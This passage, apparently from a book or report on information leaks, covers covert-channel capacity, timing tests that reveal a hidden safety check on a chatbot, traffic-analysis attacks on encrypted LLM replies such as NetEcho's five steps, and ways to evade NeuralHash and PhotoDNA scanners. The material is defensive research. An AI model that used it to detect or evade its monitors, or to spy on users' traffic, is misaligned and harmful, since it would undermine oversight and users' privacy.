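To compare a channel with the thresholds, an evaluator needs its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information without errors. Gligor recommends Millen's method, which is based on Shannon's information theory. The method assumes the worst case, in which no other program disturbs the channel and the two processes need no time to coordinate.

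Suppose a sender has two signals. One makes the receiver wait for 1 unit of time and the other for 2 units. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly *t* units. Every message begins with either the short signal, which leaves *t* − 1 units for the rest, or the long one, which leaves *t* − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

There is one message of length 1, and there are two of length 2, three of length 3, five of length 4 and eight of length 5. In the long run the number grows by a constant factor *x* for each extra unit of time. Putting N(t) = x^t into the equation and dividing by x^t gives

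x^-1 + x^-2 = 1

or x² = x + 1, whose positive solution is x = (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618. A choice among N messages carries log2 N bits, so the capacity is log2 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit. If a unit lasts 10 milliseconds, that comes to 69 bits per second.

The sender must use the short signal about 62 per cent of the time to reach this rate. If he used both signals equally often, a signal would take 1.5 units on average, and he would send about 67 bits per second. The gain from using the short signal more often is small here, but it grows when the signals differ more in length.

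At 69 bits per second, the channel is below the Orange Book's "high" mark, but it is 69 times the rate that was acceptable in most settings and almost 700 times the rate at which the system should be able to audit it. It could leak one of Gligor's 64-bit keys in under a second. To slow the channel below 1 bit per second, the designer would have to lengthen each unit from 10 milliseconds to about 700. The designer could instead make the receiver wait 2 units whichever signal the sender chose, so that the waiting time carried no information.

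Gligor applies the method to two real channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. In the faster one, the sender either fills the table the system uses to track files or leaves room in it, and the receiver finds out which by trying to open a file. Its capacity was 47.63 bits per second. The slower one, the directory channel, reached 0.512 bits per second, which is slow enough to be acceptable for most purposes but fast enough to need auditing.

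### How soon a hidden check shows

A hidden check on a chatbot leaks information if it affects something that customers can observe, even though, unlike a spy's program, it isn't designed to signal to anyone. The operator can adapt Kemmerer's matrix by listing everything the check might change, such as the time a reply takes, its length, the error messages or the bill, and noting who can see each one.

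Take reply times. Suppose the check adds 5 milliseconds to replies whose timing already varies with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. One slow reply tells a customer almost nothing, but he can compare the average of many replies with the check and many without it. The number he needs in each group is about

n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation and *d* is the delay. The values z₁ and z₂ depend on how often he is willing to be wrong. If he accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a check that isn't there and a 5 per cent chance of missing one that is, both are 1.645. With σ = 20 and *d* = 5, *n* comes to about 350, so he needs 700 timings altogether. At one message per second this takes less than 12 minutes.

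An operator could make this rough estimate for his own service. It assumes that the timings are independent and vary equally in both groups, and that nothing except the check makes one group slower. A customer would therefore alternate between the two kinds of message, in case the servers are busier at some times. Above all, he needs some replies without the check, which he may get if the check covers only certain accounts or subjects, or if he recorded timings before the company introduced it. If the check has always run on every message and takes the same time for each, he has nothing to compare.

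The operator can change the numbers in several ways:

| What the operator does | Timings needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 350 |
| Adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 ms | about 700 |
| Adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 60 ms | about 3,500 |
| Speeds up the check so that it adds only 1 ms | about 8,700 |
| Sends every reply after the same fixed time | no number is enough |

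Random delays only make the customer send more messages. If the delays are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds also slows the average reply by about 100 milliseconds. Padding every reply to a fixed time can work better with less delay. In this example, the operator could send every reply 85 milliseconds after the average unchecked reply would have been ready. Even with the check, only about one reply in 30,000 would then be late, if the delays follow a normal distribution. Lampson called this approach masking. The customer decides in advance what the outside world will see, and the system slows the program down or generates spurious activity to match.

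Fixed padding adds much more delay when natural reply times vary widely. A chatbot may take one second to give a short answer and a minute to give a long one, and few customers would wait a minute for every answer. The operator could instead round each reply time up to the next multiple of, say, 100 milliseconds. If most replies fall well inside one interval, this helps because the customer then needs several thousand timings to detect the extra 5 milliseconds. But if the average reply falls on a boundary, the extra 5 milliseconds push about a tenth of all replies into the next interval, and roughly 550 timings per group are enough.

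The Orange Book's thresholds would falsely reassure this operator. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a single timing in the original example carries at most ½ log2(1 + (2.5/20)²) bits, or about 0.011, where 2.5 is half of the 5-millisecond gap. At one message per second, that is far below the rate at which a system should be able to audit a channel. But the existence of a check is a one-bit secret, so even a very slow leak will reveal it before long, and the customer doesn't need to measure again once he knows.

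The check's verdicts are harder to learn through the same leak. If the check took 5 milliseconds longer whenever it flagged a message, the customer would have to send that message hundreds of times to learn whether it was flagged. The operator might notice the repetition, although a patient customer could spread the messages over weeks and several accounts.

### Channels that nobody listed

All these calculations start from a list of channels, and no one can be sure the list is complete. Lampson thought it unlikely that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Kemmerer says his matrix can make analysts more confident that they have found every channel but does not guarantee it. The lecture notes *Detecting Covert Channels* say the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels, although Kemmerer gave criteria for both.

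Analysts miss some leaks because of how they model the machine. Kemmerer assumed a single processor that runs one process at a time. If a computer has two processors, programs on each can slow each other down by competing for the connection to memory, and a description of the software alone won't show this. Gligor notes that several channels used in parallel can leak at roughly the sum of their rates, but the Orange Book didn't require developers to consider this.

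An operator who hides a monitor faces the same difficulty, and may also have overlooked some observers. Even if the operator pads the reply times, a customer whose bill includes the check's computing costs could notice the increase by comparing it with an earlier bill. Padding the reply times also doesn't conceal the sizes of the encrypted packets that carry a chatbot's replies. An eavesdropper can sometimes use those sizes to infer the subject of a conversation without decrypting the packets.

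## Encrypted chatbot traffic: what packet sizes and timing reveal

Messages between a user and a chatbot cross the internet in encrypted packets. The usual encryption protocol, TLS, hides the words from anyone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, but it doesn't hide each packet's size, timing or direction. The ciphers that TLS normally uses add only a small constant to the length of a message, so an eavesdropper who knows the constant can work out how many characters a packet holds.

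A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and most services send the tokens as soon as they are ready so that the user can start reading. This is called streaming, and it turns a reply into a long series of packets whose sizes follow the lengths of the words. If the chatbot sent each reply in one piece, the eavesdropper would learn only its total length and how long it took.

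### Guessing words from their lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed that an eavesdropper can sometimes turn this series back into text. In one example, a chatbot replies "I need more details about your rash." If we count the space before each word, the tokens have 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1 characters. Many services re-sent the whole reply so far with every new token, but an eavesdropper can still find each new token's length by subtracting the previous message's size from the current one. If each message carried 100 bytes of overhead, the first four would measure 101, 106, 111 and 119 bytes.

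Many sentences fit the same token lengths. Weiss and colleagues calculate that "She has a ____ and a ____" has 795,600 possible completions with a four-letter and a five-letter noun. They therefore trained a language model on several hundred thousand GPT-4 replies to translate lengths into likely English. Chatbots' stock opening phrases made this easier. One-character tokens are almost always punctuation, which shows roughly where sentences end, and a second model used the guess at one sentence as context for the next.

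In a test on 10,000 replies, the attack got the topic of the first sentence right in 54.5 per cent of cases and reproduced that sentence almost exactly in 29 per cent. For entire replies, the figures fell to 38 and 5.5 per cent. The standard for a correct topic was generous. When the chatbot wrote that certain foods help with "mental focus and productivity", the attack's output of "weight loss and inflammation" counted as correct. On traffic captured from OpenAI's and Microsoft's chatbots, the topic was counted as correct for between 30 and 53 per cent of first sentences. OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) sent tokens in pairs, which cut the figure to 17.7 per cent.

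Weiss and colleagues proposed three remedies. A provider can pad each message with random filler, send tokens in groups, or wait and send the finished reply at once. Waiting hides the word lengths completely, but users see nothing until the reply is finished. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models for other companies, chose padding in March 2024.

### Whisper Leak: recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may not need to read the messages. A government, for example, might only want to know who is asking a chatbot about a banned subject. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this, using 28 models from many of the main providers. The eavesdropper in the study is passive, meaning he records packets but doesn't alter, delay or decrypt them.

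The two Microsoft researchers chose the legality of money laundering as the sensitive topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, from "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" to queries about legal precedents, and asked each model every version 100 times. They also used as many as 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, each asked once. For every reply, they recorded only the packet sizes and the times between packets. They then trained three kinds of classifier to identify the money-laundering conversations and tested them on 20 versions of the question not used in training.

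The classifiers' score, AUPRC, averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold for flagging usually raises precision and lowers recall. A perfect classifier would score 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent here.

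McDonald and Bar Or say that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98 per cent, but their table shows 13 at 98 or more and 17 above 97. Mistral Large's score rounded to 100 per cent. Google's Gemini models scored between 82 and 84 per cent, and Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71 per cent. Packet sizes usually revealed far more than timing. The best classifier that used only timing scored 64 per cent on Mistral Large.

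The researchers collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o and found that all three of the attack's classifiers improved as the training set grew. Making the model's replies more random had no clear effect on the attack.

### Why precision matters more than accuracy

Almost half the conversations in this experiment were about money laundering, but hardly any would be in real traffic. Suppose an internet provider monitors 1,000,100 conversations, and 100 of them are about money laundering, or one for every 10,000 on other topics.

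| Classifier | Correct flags | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 99.99% | – |
| Catches 90% of the topic, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 90 | 10,000 | 99.0% | 0.9% |
| Catches 10% of the topic, wrongly flags one in a million of the rest | 10 | 1 | 99.99% | 91% |

More than 99 per cent of the people the second classifier flags asked about something else, even though the classifier sounds impressive. The third would be much more useful to a secret police force, although it misses most of its targets and is only about as accurate as a classifier that does nothing.

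McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio of 10,000 to 1. For 17 models, they report 100 per cent precision while catching 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations, and for eight of those models they report the same precision even while catching half of them.

These projections are fragile. The figures in the table are consistent with a test of about 2,343 background questions. A classifier that wrongly flagged none of them gets a projected precision of 100 per cent. A single false alarm implies a rate of about 4.3 per 10,000 conversations, which lowers projected precision at 10 per cent recall to 2.3 per cent, the score of several models in the table. Even with no false alarms in 2,343 questions, the true rate could be as high as one in 780. To demonstrate 90 per cent precision at that recall, the researchers would have needed about 2.7 million background conversations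 without a false alarm. They advise readers to interpret the projections conservatively.

An eavesdropper can make up for some of this by watching the same person for longer. If a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary conversation in a thousand, it will wrongly flag two in a row about one time in a million, provided the errors are independent. The errors may not be independent, since people return to the same subjects.

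### What padding and batching cost

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. Their summary uses GPT-4o-mini, which was both easy to attack and unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Attack score before and after | Cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding: filler of random length in each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Some extra bandwidth | Timing, number of packets, approximate total length |
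| Batching: five tokens per packet | 98.2% → 94.8% | Text appears in bursts | Size and timing of each group |
| Packet injection: fake packets at random moments | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | Real packets, mixed in with the fake ones |

Batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. Batching wasn't enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already sent almost 18 tokens per packet and still scored 84 per cent.

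Even the small drops in the table can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. Microsoft's version of GPT-4o scored 90 per cent without special defence, and its projected precision at 10,000 to 1 was about 1 per cent at best. This helps explain why McDonald and Bar Or thought padding probably reduced the attack to a level with no practical risk, at least with current techniques.

Random padding also works better against an eavesdropper than random delays do against a probing customer, because the eavesdropper sees each conversation only once and can't repeat it to average out the noise. Some averaging still happens within a long reply. If the provider adds between 0 and 15 random bytes to each of 300 tokens, the eavesdropper can no longer read off individual words, but the total padding will usually fall within about 160 bytes of its average. He can then estimate the length of a 1,350-character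 reply to within about 12 per cent, and he can still count the packets.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All 28 attack scores date from before the fixes.

A provider could go further and send packets of equal size at a constant rate. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) says such schemes use over 100 per cent extra bandwidth, and argues that no efficient service can eliminate the leak entirely. Defences that use less bandwidth often hide one feature and leave another exposed. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) describes a re-examination of nine defences designed to hide which websites a user visits, most of which failed against newer attacks. Attackers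 used timing against a defence that made all packets the same size, and packet size and direction against one that relied on random delays.

### NetEcho: conversations behind someone else's chatbot

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined where providers had installed such defences. They sorted AI applications into seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves. These chatbots combined batching with padding, and the researchers did not attack them.

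A provider's defenses often don't protect people using chatbots that other companies build on its model. Suppose a clinic's website sends patients' questions to GPT-4o. The provider may batch or pad the replies it sends to the clinic's server, but the server unpacks them and often forwards them to the patient one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the patient can then see the length of each token again. The clinic may not know about this, and popular software for building chatbots offers no padding.

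NetEcho tries to recover both the user's question and the reply. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker uses the same application as an ordinary customer, asks it thousands of questions and records the traffic for each reply.
2. A classifier estimates the topic of the victim's conversation from its traffic, and a search finds the recorded conversations with the most similar traffic.
3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes a likely reply, using those conversations as examples. At each position it may choose only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets.
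4. A second model guesses the question that led to the reply.
5. The attacker puts the guessed questions to the application and compares the new traffic with the victim's. He adds the closest matches to his examples and tries again, up to three times.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on structured medical questionnaires and contract clauses. With ten possible topics, the classifier was correct in about 90 per cent of cases for a GPT-based chatbot that forwarded tokens one at a time. It was correct in 73 per cent of cases for medical conversations over GPT-4o's own API, which grouped tokens together. The full attack "succeeded" on an average of 95 per cent of conversations. It required $55 in API fees and about 150 hours of graphics-processor time for 1,200 conversations.

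The attack counts as successful if its output has an average similarity of at least 50 per cent to the original text, and much of that similarity was easy to achieve. The medical questions all followed a template, so the examples found in step 2 already scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning before the attack had reconstructed anything. The contract data are more convincing. For the GPT-based chatbot, the character-by-character similarity of the replies rose from 0.42 to 0.86, but that of the questions rose only from 0.31 to 0.45. An eavesdropper who already knows what kind of document a law firm handles could probably read much of such a reply. The results are weaker evidence that the attack would work on an open-ended conversation on any subject.

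The team also simulated stronger defences. Adding up to 20 per cent fake packets reduced topic accuracy by only about two percentage points on average, while doubling the number of packets cut it to between 12 and 39 per cent. Padding hides word lengths but not how many tokens arrive together, so its effect varied widely between services. For the GPT-based chatbot, the number of tokens arriving together was almost useless for identifying topics, and accuracy fell to about 11 per cent, hardly better than chance. DeepSeek's system predicts several tokens at once and sends more of them together when it predicts correctly, so the pattern depends on the text. From this pattern alone, the classifier still identified 73 per cent of medical topics and about 54 per cent of legal ones.

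### Changing the model, the wording and the settings

These studies are hard to compare because they use different data and measures. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected 60,000 conversations in a uniform way by sending 60 prompts to each of ten models, 100 times per prompt. The prompts fell into six categories, including code generation, summarisation and adversarial requests.

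The model could be identified from its traffic with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives each model equal weight. The category of prompt was harder to identify. The paper's summary gives 76.7 per cent, but its detailed results show 67.4 per cent from the reply packets alone, compared with 16.7 per cent for guessing. The main clue to the model was the size and spacing of bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. Covert-channel analysts measure leaks in bits, and the number of bytes in each burst revealed about 3.0 of the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten models apart.

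They then varied the conditions:

| Change | Accuracy in identifying the model |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions before and after each prompt | 93.2% → 69.5% |
| A different temperature (a setting for how random replies are) | 93.2% → between 75.0% and 88.8% |
| Twenty candidate models instead of five | 98.5% → 92.2% |

The benchmark also covers groups of AI agents that work on a task together. With ten possible tasks, the classifier identified the correct one from a single agent's traffic in 66.5 or 78 per cent of cases, depending on how the agents were organised. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on one form of organisation and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent.

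### How much risk for real users?

Researchers disagree about how worried users should be. Zhang and colleagues consider existing defences ineffective in practice, while McDonald and Bar Or think padding has probably dealt with the immediate danger. They differ partly because McDonald and Bar Or measured the link that the provider controls, whereas Zhang and colleagues included links where another company had undone the provider's defences. They also disagree about which companies pad their API traffic. Zhang and colleagues knew of none except Cloudflare, but McDonald and Bar Or, publishing within weeks of them, report that OpenAI and Microsoft had begun to do so.

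The attacks would probably work less well outside the laboratory. None of the four studies recorded real users' conversations. Weiss and colleagues took their 10,000 test replies from a public collection of dialogues generated with GPT-4, and the other three teams sent the prompts themselves. *Whisper Leak* tested whether a classifier could distinguish rewordings of one narrow question from random Quora questions, few of which would have resembled it. A classifier used in practice would also have to distinguish questions about money laundering from questions about tax fraud and bank regulation. Pouryousef and colleagues ran fairly small models on their own server and assumed that the attacker knew all the possible answers in advance and could tell where each conversation began and ended.

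A state, however, could collect far more training data than any of these teams and follow a person for months. McDonald and Bar Or tested only single questions, and they note that longer conversations probably leak more. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) argues that earlier attacks ignored too much of the available traffic and don't carry over to agents. Its method, AgentPrint, identified which agent a person was using with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.866, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

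A targeted attack on a specialised application therefore seems realistic, especially if the application forwards tokens one at a time. Mass surveillance for rare topics seems less realistic, because nobody has shown a low enough false-alarm rate on real traffic.

### Can an eavesdropper see a safeguard at work?

These attacks recover what users discuss, not a monitor's assessment of them. A customer learns little from the packet sizes in his own conversations because his browser already decrypts the replies. The relevant adversary is an outsider who wants to know whose messages a safeguard has blocked.

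No published study seems to measure whether a safeguard's activity shows up in encrypted traffic. Some of it plausibly would, because when a safeguard stops a reply halfway, the packets stop too. Weiss and colleagues observe that refusals nearly always follow a recognisable pattern and often repeat the subject of the request, but they couldn't test this because their data contained no refusals. In the *Whisper Leak* experiment, some providers' content filters blocked a few of the Quora questions, which only reduced the number of samples.

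The closest evidence is the benchmark's category of adversarial requests, which made up a sixth of the data. The classifier found 71 per cent of them with 66 per cent precision. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of other conversations. If only one request in a thousand were adversarial, about 99 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The classifier also identified the type of prompt, not whether a safeguard blocked it, and a safeguard may let an adversarial prompt through or block a harmless one.

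An eavesdropper might more easily notice a safeguard that quietly switches a conversation to another model, but would need examples of traffic from both models. In the benchmark, the classifier recognised two models in 100 and 96.7 per cent of cases, even though they shared the same base and differed only in later training.

Monitors can also leak information through their own connections. If a company's classifier sends a message to a separate review system whenever it flags a conversation, anyone who can watch that link can count the flags and perhaps use their timing to link them to particular users. An internet provider usually can't see such a link, but an insider or the company that hosts the servers might.

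This leak is much easier to close than the one in streamed replies, because nobody is waiting to read a log as it arrives. The company could send one encrypted block of a fixed size every minute, whether or not the classifier had flagged anything. A one-megabyte block would hold a thousand one-kilobyte records and use only about 0.13 megabits per second. As long as the records fit, the traffic would look the same on a quiet day as during an attack. Urgent alerts are harder to hide, since they might wait up to a minute for the next block.

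## NeuralHash: a scanning model extracted from Apple's phones

In August 2021 Apple proposed a monitor whose first stage would run on the phones of the people it monitored, unlike a chatbot's safeguards, which an eavesdropper can watch only from outside. The company wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, without looking at anyone's other pictures. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces a picture to a short code. Outsiders were running the network on their own computers within two weeks of the announcement.

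### From a photograph to 96 bits

Scanners of this kind compare hashes, which are codes that a perceptual hash function computes from pictures. The function is supposed to give pictures that look alike the same hash or a similar one. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) gives the example of a colour photograph and its black-and-white copy, which share a NeuralHash.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) explain how NeuralHash works in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*. The device shrinks the picture to 360 by 360 pixels, and a network with 1.8 million parameters turns it into a list of 128 numbers. Apple trained the network on pairs of pictures so that the lists would be close together for a picture and an altered copy, and far apart for two different pictures.

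The device then turns the 128 numbers into 96 bits. We can think of the list as a point in a space with 128 dimensions, and of each bit as a flat boundary through the middle of that space. The bit is 1 if the point lies on one side and 0 if it lies on the other. An altered copy lands near the original, so it usually falls on the same side of every boundary. If the boundaries are random and the two points lie in directions θ degrees apart, all 96 bits agree with probability

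P = (1 − θ/180)^96

The chance of an exact match is 59 per cent at one degree, 7 per cent at five degrees, and one in 2^96, or about one in 8 × 10^28, at 90 degrees. The network therefore has to place copies of an image very close together for their codes to match.

### What Apple published and what it protected

Apple (2021) described the rest of the system in a security review. Child-safety organisations would supply the codes of known abuse images. Apple would keep only codes that at least two organisations under different governments had submitted independently, so that no single government could add pictures it disliked. It would then "blind" the list (encrypt it in a way that still allows comparisons) and include it in the operating system. According to TidBITS (2021), the blinding secret would stay on Apple's servers.

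Whenever a customer uploaded a photo, the phone would compare its code with the blinded list and attach the result in an encrypted "safety voucher", which the phone couldn't read. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photos only when an account exceeded a threshold, initially 30 matches. Phones would also mix in fake vouchers so that Apple couldn't count the matches below the threshold. Before the announcement, an outside cryptographer assessed this protocol in *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021).

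Above the threshold, a second hash function on Apple's servers would check low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Human reviewers would look at any that matched again, and Apple would report confirmed cases to a child-safety organisation.

| Part of the system | How Apple protected it | Its state in late August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching procedure, threshold, human review | It published them | Public |
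| Codes on the list, and whether a photo matched | Cryptography, with a secret on its servers | Still unreadable to outsiders |
| The NeuralHash network | It released little documentation | Running on other people's computers |
| The second hash function | It kept the function on its servers | Unknown to outsiders |

Apple had a reason not to hide the network too well, since it wanted outsiders to be able to confirm that phones compared photos only with the blinded list. It also promised to publish a fingerprint of the list so that customers could check that they all had the same one. Other companies reveal much less. Caudill (2021) notes that scanning for abuse images traditionally depends on obscurity, and that Dropbox refuses to disclose anything meaningful about how it scans customers' files. One aim of this secrecy is to stop criminals from finding out which pictures investigators have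 already catalogued.

### Thirteen days

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). Apple published its security review on 13 August, the same day MacRumors covered it in *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021).

On Wednesday 18 August, a GitHub user called AsuharietYgvar published a version of NeuralHash that ran outside the phone. The network was already in iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's operating system that Apple released before announcing the plan. Schneier (2021) reported this the same day in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*. Early tests showed that the codes survived resizing and compression but not cropping, although Apple had listed cropping among the changes NeuralHash was designed to handle.

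Within hours, according to Vice, someone else had produced two clearly different pictures with the same code, which cryptographers call a collision. On 24 August, wiert.me (2021) published a list of links that includes a catalogue of collisions between unaltered pictures in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image models.

Apple told Vice that the outsiders had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, that it had never meant the algorithm to be secret, and that a second, non-public algorithm would check the results. Five days before the network appeared on GitHub, Apple had written in its review that NeuralHash was part of the operating system's code and that security researchers could inspect it, which supports its claim about secrecy. But it hadn't published the training data or said much about the training, so researchers had to extract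 the network themselves. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

Apple never released a final version of the scan. Fortune (2021) reported on 3 September that the company had delayed the launch. Apple told Wired on 7 December 2022 that it had dropped the plan, according to iClarified's *Apple Abandons Planned 'Backdoor' for iPhone* (2022). IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023) reports that Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in a 2023 reply to a child-safety group. He wrote that scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, lead to bulk surveillance and create demand for searches of encrypted messages.

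Those reasons would apply even if nobody had extracted the network. The extraction may have contributed to the delay, which came 16 days later, but privacy groups had attacked the plan from the beginning.

### Framing someone and hiding something

People could have tried to abuse the scanner in two ways. They might have tried to frame an innocent customer by sending him harmless pictures with codes on the list, or to change the codes of their own illegal pictures so that the pictures no longer matched.

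Struppek and colleagues tested the first possibility with a network they had extracted from a Mac. They tried to alter each of 10,000 ordinary pictures so that the network would give it a code from a stand-in list, which they had made from 20,580 photographs of dogs. They succeeded with 91 per cent of the pictures, and the changes were usually hard to notice.

To frame a real customer, an attacker would also have needed codes from Apple's list, which the blinding hid. But the blog Educated Guesswork points out that anyone who has a catalogued picture and knows NeuralHash can compute the picture's code. The attacker would still have to get more than 30 pictures into the victim's account, and then get them past a second hash function that he couldn't examine and a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at Berkeley, told Vice that attackers could at most annoy Apple's reviewers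 with garbage images.

Those later checks can't catch someone who hides illegal pictures from the scan, because a photo that doesn't match never reaches them. Struppek and colleagues found that small changes to a photo could also prevent a match. An attacker with his own copy of the network can test such changes as often as he likes without Apple finding out. Apple's security requirements for the scan covered false accusations and secret changes to the software or the database, but not evasion. The network's obscurity was therefore one of the few obstacles to evasion, and it was gone 13 days after the announcement.

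No one has reported a failure in the cryptography, but this is weak evidence of its strength because Apple never switched the system on and attackers had little reason to try to break it.

### How often would innocent photos match?

Once researchers had the network, they could also check its accuracy. Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photographs with a list of real abuse images and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million when it set the threshold. At that rate, someone with a million photos would expect one false match. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is below one in 10^32, and even a library of five million photos would meet Apple's promised limit of one wrongly flagged account in a trillion.

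Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found far more collisions among faces. With an ideal 96-bit code, it would take about 2^48 (280 trillion) pictures for two to collide by chance. In a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs, the first collision between different pictures came after about 70,000, and the whole set contained 12 collisions. They found none in a set of pictures without people. They attribute the difference to the codes for faces, whose bits were less evenly distributed and less independent. Apple reproduced all their results. They claim to be the first to demonstrate natural collisions in NeuralHash, but the ImageNet catalogue was already online in August 2021.

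In a set of 100 million face photographs, an estimated 5 per cent would have the same code as a different picture in the set. This share grows with the size of the set, because each picture is compared with all the others. It doesn't mean that Apple would have flagged 5 per cent of innocent photos.

Counting pairs gives an estimate closer to Apple's situation. The celebrity photographs form 20.5 billion pairs, so the 12 collisions amount to one per 1.7 billion pairs. If a list held 200,000 pictures as similar to each other as these portraits, about one innocent portrait in 8,500 would match something on it, more than a hundred times the rate Apple assumed. Someone with 10,000 such portraits could still expect only about one false match, so the threshold of 30 would protect them unless they had many near-identical shots of one person that all matched together.

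The researchers also report that 65 per cent of the pictures that should have shared a code did not. This figure probably overstates how often NeuralHash fails. They included pictures that looked alike, some of which only showed a very similar pose, but Apple designed NeuralHash to recognise altered copies of the same picture. They also required codes to match exactly, although they believe Apple's system would have accepted near matches.

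NeuralHash is still on all Apple devices, and Apple hasn't disclosed what it does now. A new version seems to have appeared on Macs in early 2024 without explanation. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel extracted and tested that version too, and got very similar results.

### PhotoDNA: a secret shared with 150 organisations

Apple's network was exposed because Apple put a copy on every customer's device, much as TETRA's manufacturers had put the ciphers in every radio. Microsoft was more careful with PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool for finding known abuse images, which it developed in 2009 with the computer scientist Hany Farid. Microsoft lets other organisations use PhotoDNA under agreement but has never published the algorithm. The tool computes a 1,152-bit code for each picture, using conventional image processing instead of a neural network, and counts two pictures as a match if the distance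 between their codes is below a threshold.

More than 150 organisations use PhotoDNA, and copies of the code leaked several times. Researchers could run the leaked code but didn't know the mathematics behind it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used it to repeat their test on the celebrity photographs, with two thresholds that earlier studies had recommended:

| Threshold | False matches | Similar pictures missed |
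|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 24% |
| 175 | 32 | 18% |

Microsoft hasn't said which threshold it uses. The European Commission told the EU's Parliament and Council in 2023 that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was no more than one in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced this number to a 2019 report in which Farid doesn't explain how he arrived at it. They argue that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher.

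Their comparison depends on what the 50 billion refers to. If Farid meant comparisons between two codes, one false match in 20.5 billion pairs is fairly close to his figure, although 32 false matches would be one in 640 million. If he meant pictures checked against a whole database, their criticism is much stronger. The Commission had no published test that would have settled this, and buyers of secret TETRA ciphers were in the same position.

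In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (March 2026), Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel published the first mathematical description of a function whose outputs matched PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. It let them give an innocent picture the code of another picture, or alter a picture so that PhotoDNA no longer recognised it. Their attacks succeeded nearly every time, in seconds or minutes on a laptop. They could also recover rough shapes in a picture from its code, although Farid had called the codes irreversible. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the current version.

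Researchers who could run PhotoDNA but not see inside it had earlier needed hours on parallel machines to attack it, and had produced only approximate matches. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024), also published before the description appeared, found that PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ held up fairly well against attackers who could see only their outputs. Secrecy therefore gave PhotoDNA some protection, and for longer than it protected Apple's undocumented network, but it also delayed the discovery of basic weaknesses in PhotoDNA for about 16 years. Replacing the function would take a lot of work, since organisations would have to recompute the codes in their databases from the original pictures.

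### Is a server enough?

Apple gave customers no access to its second hash function. Educated Guesswork notes that this made the function harder to examine and easier to replace. Customers do receive answers from most models on servers, however, and those answers reveal something about how the model was built.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) measured how much of a commercial model could be recovered from its answers alone. OpenAI and Google had kept the sizes and designs of their newest models secret, but their APIs gave customers some information about the probability of each possible next token. A model's final layer is a table of weights that converts a list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The length of the first list is the model's width. With enough scores, the researchers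 could work out both the width and the final layer.

OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
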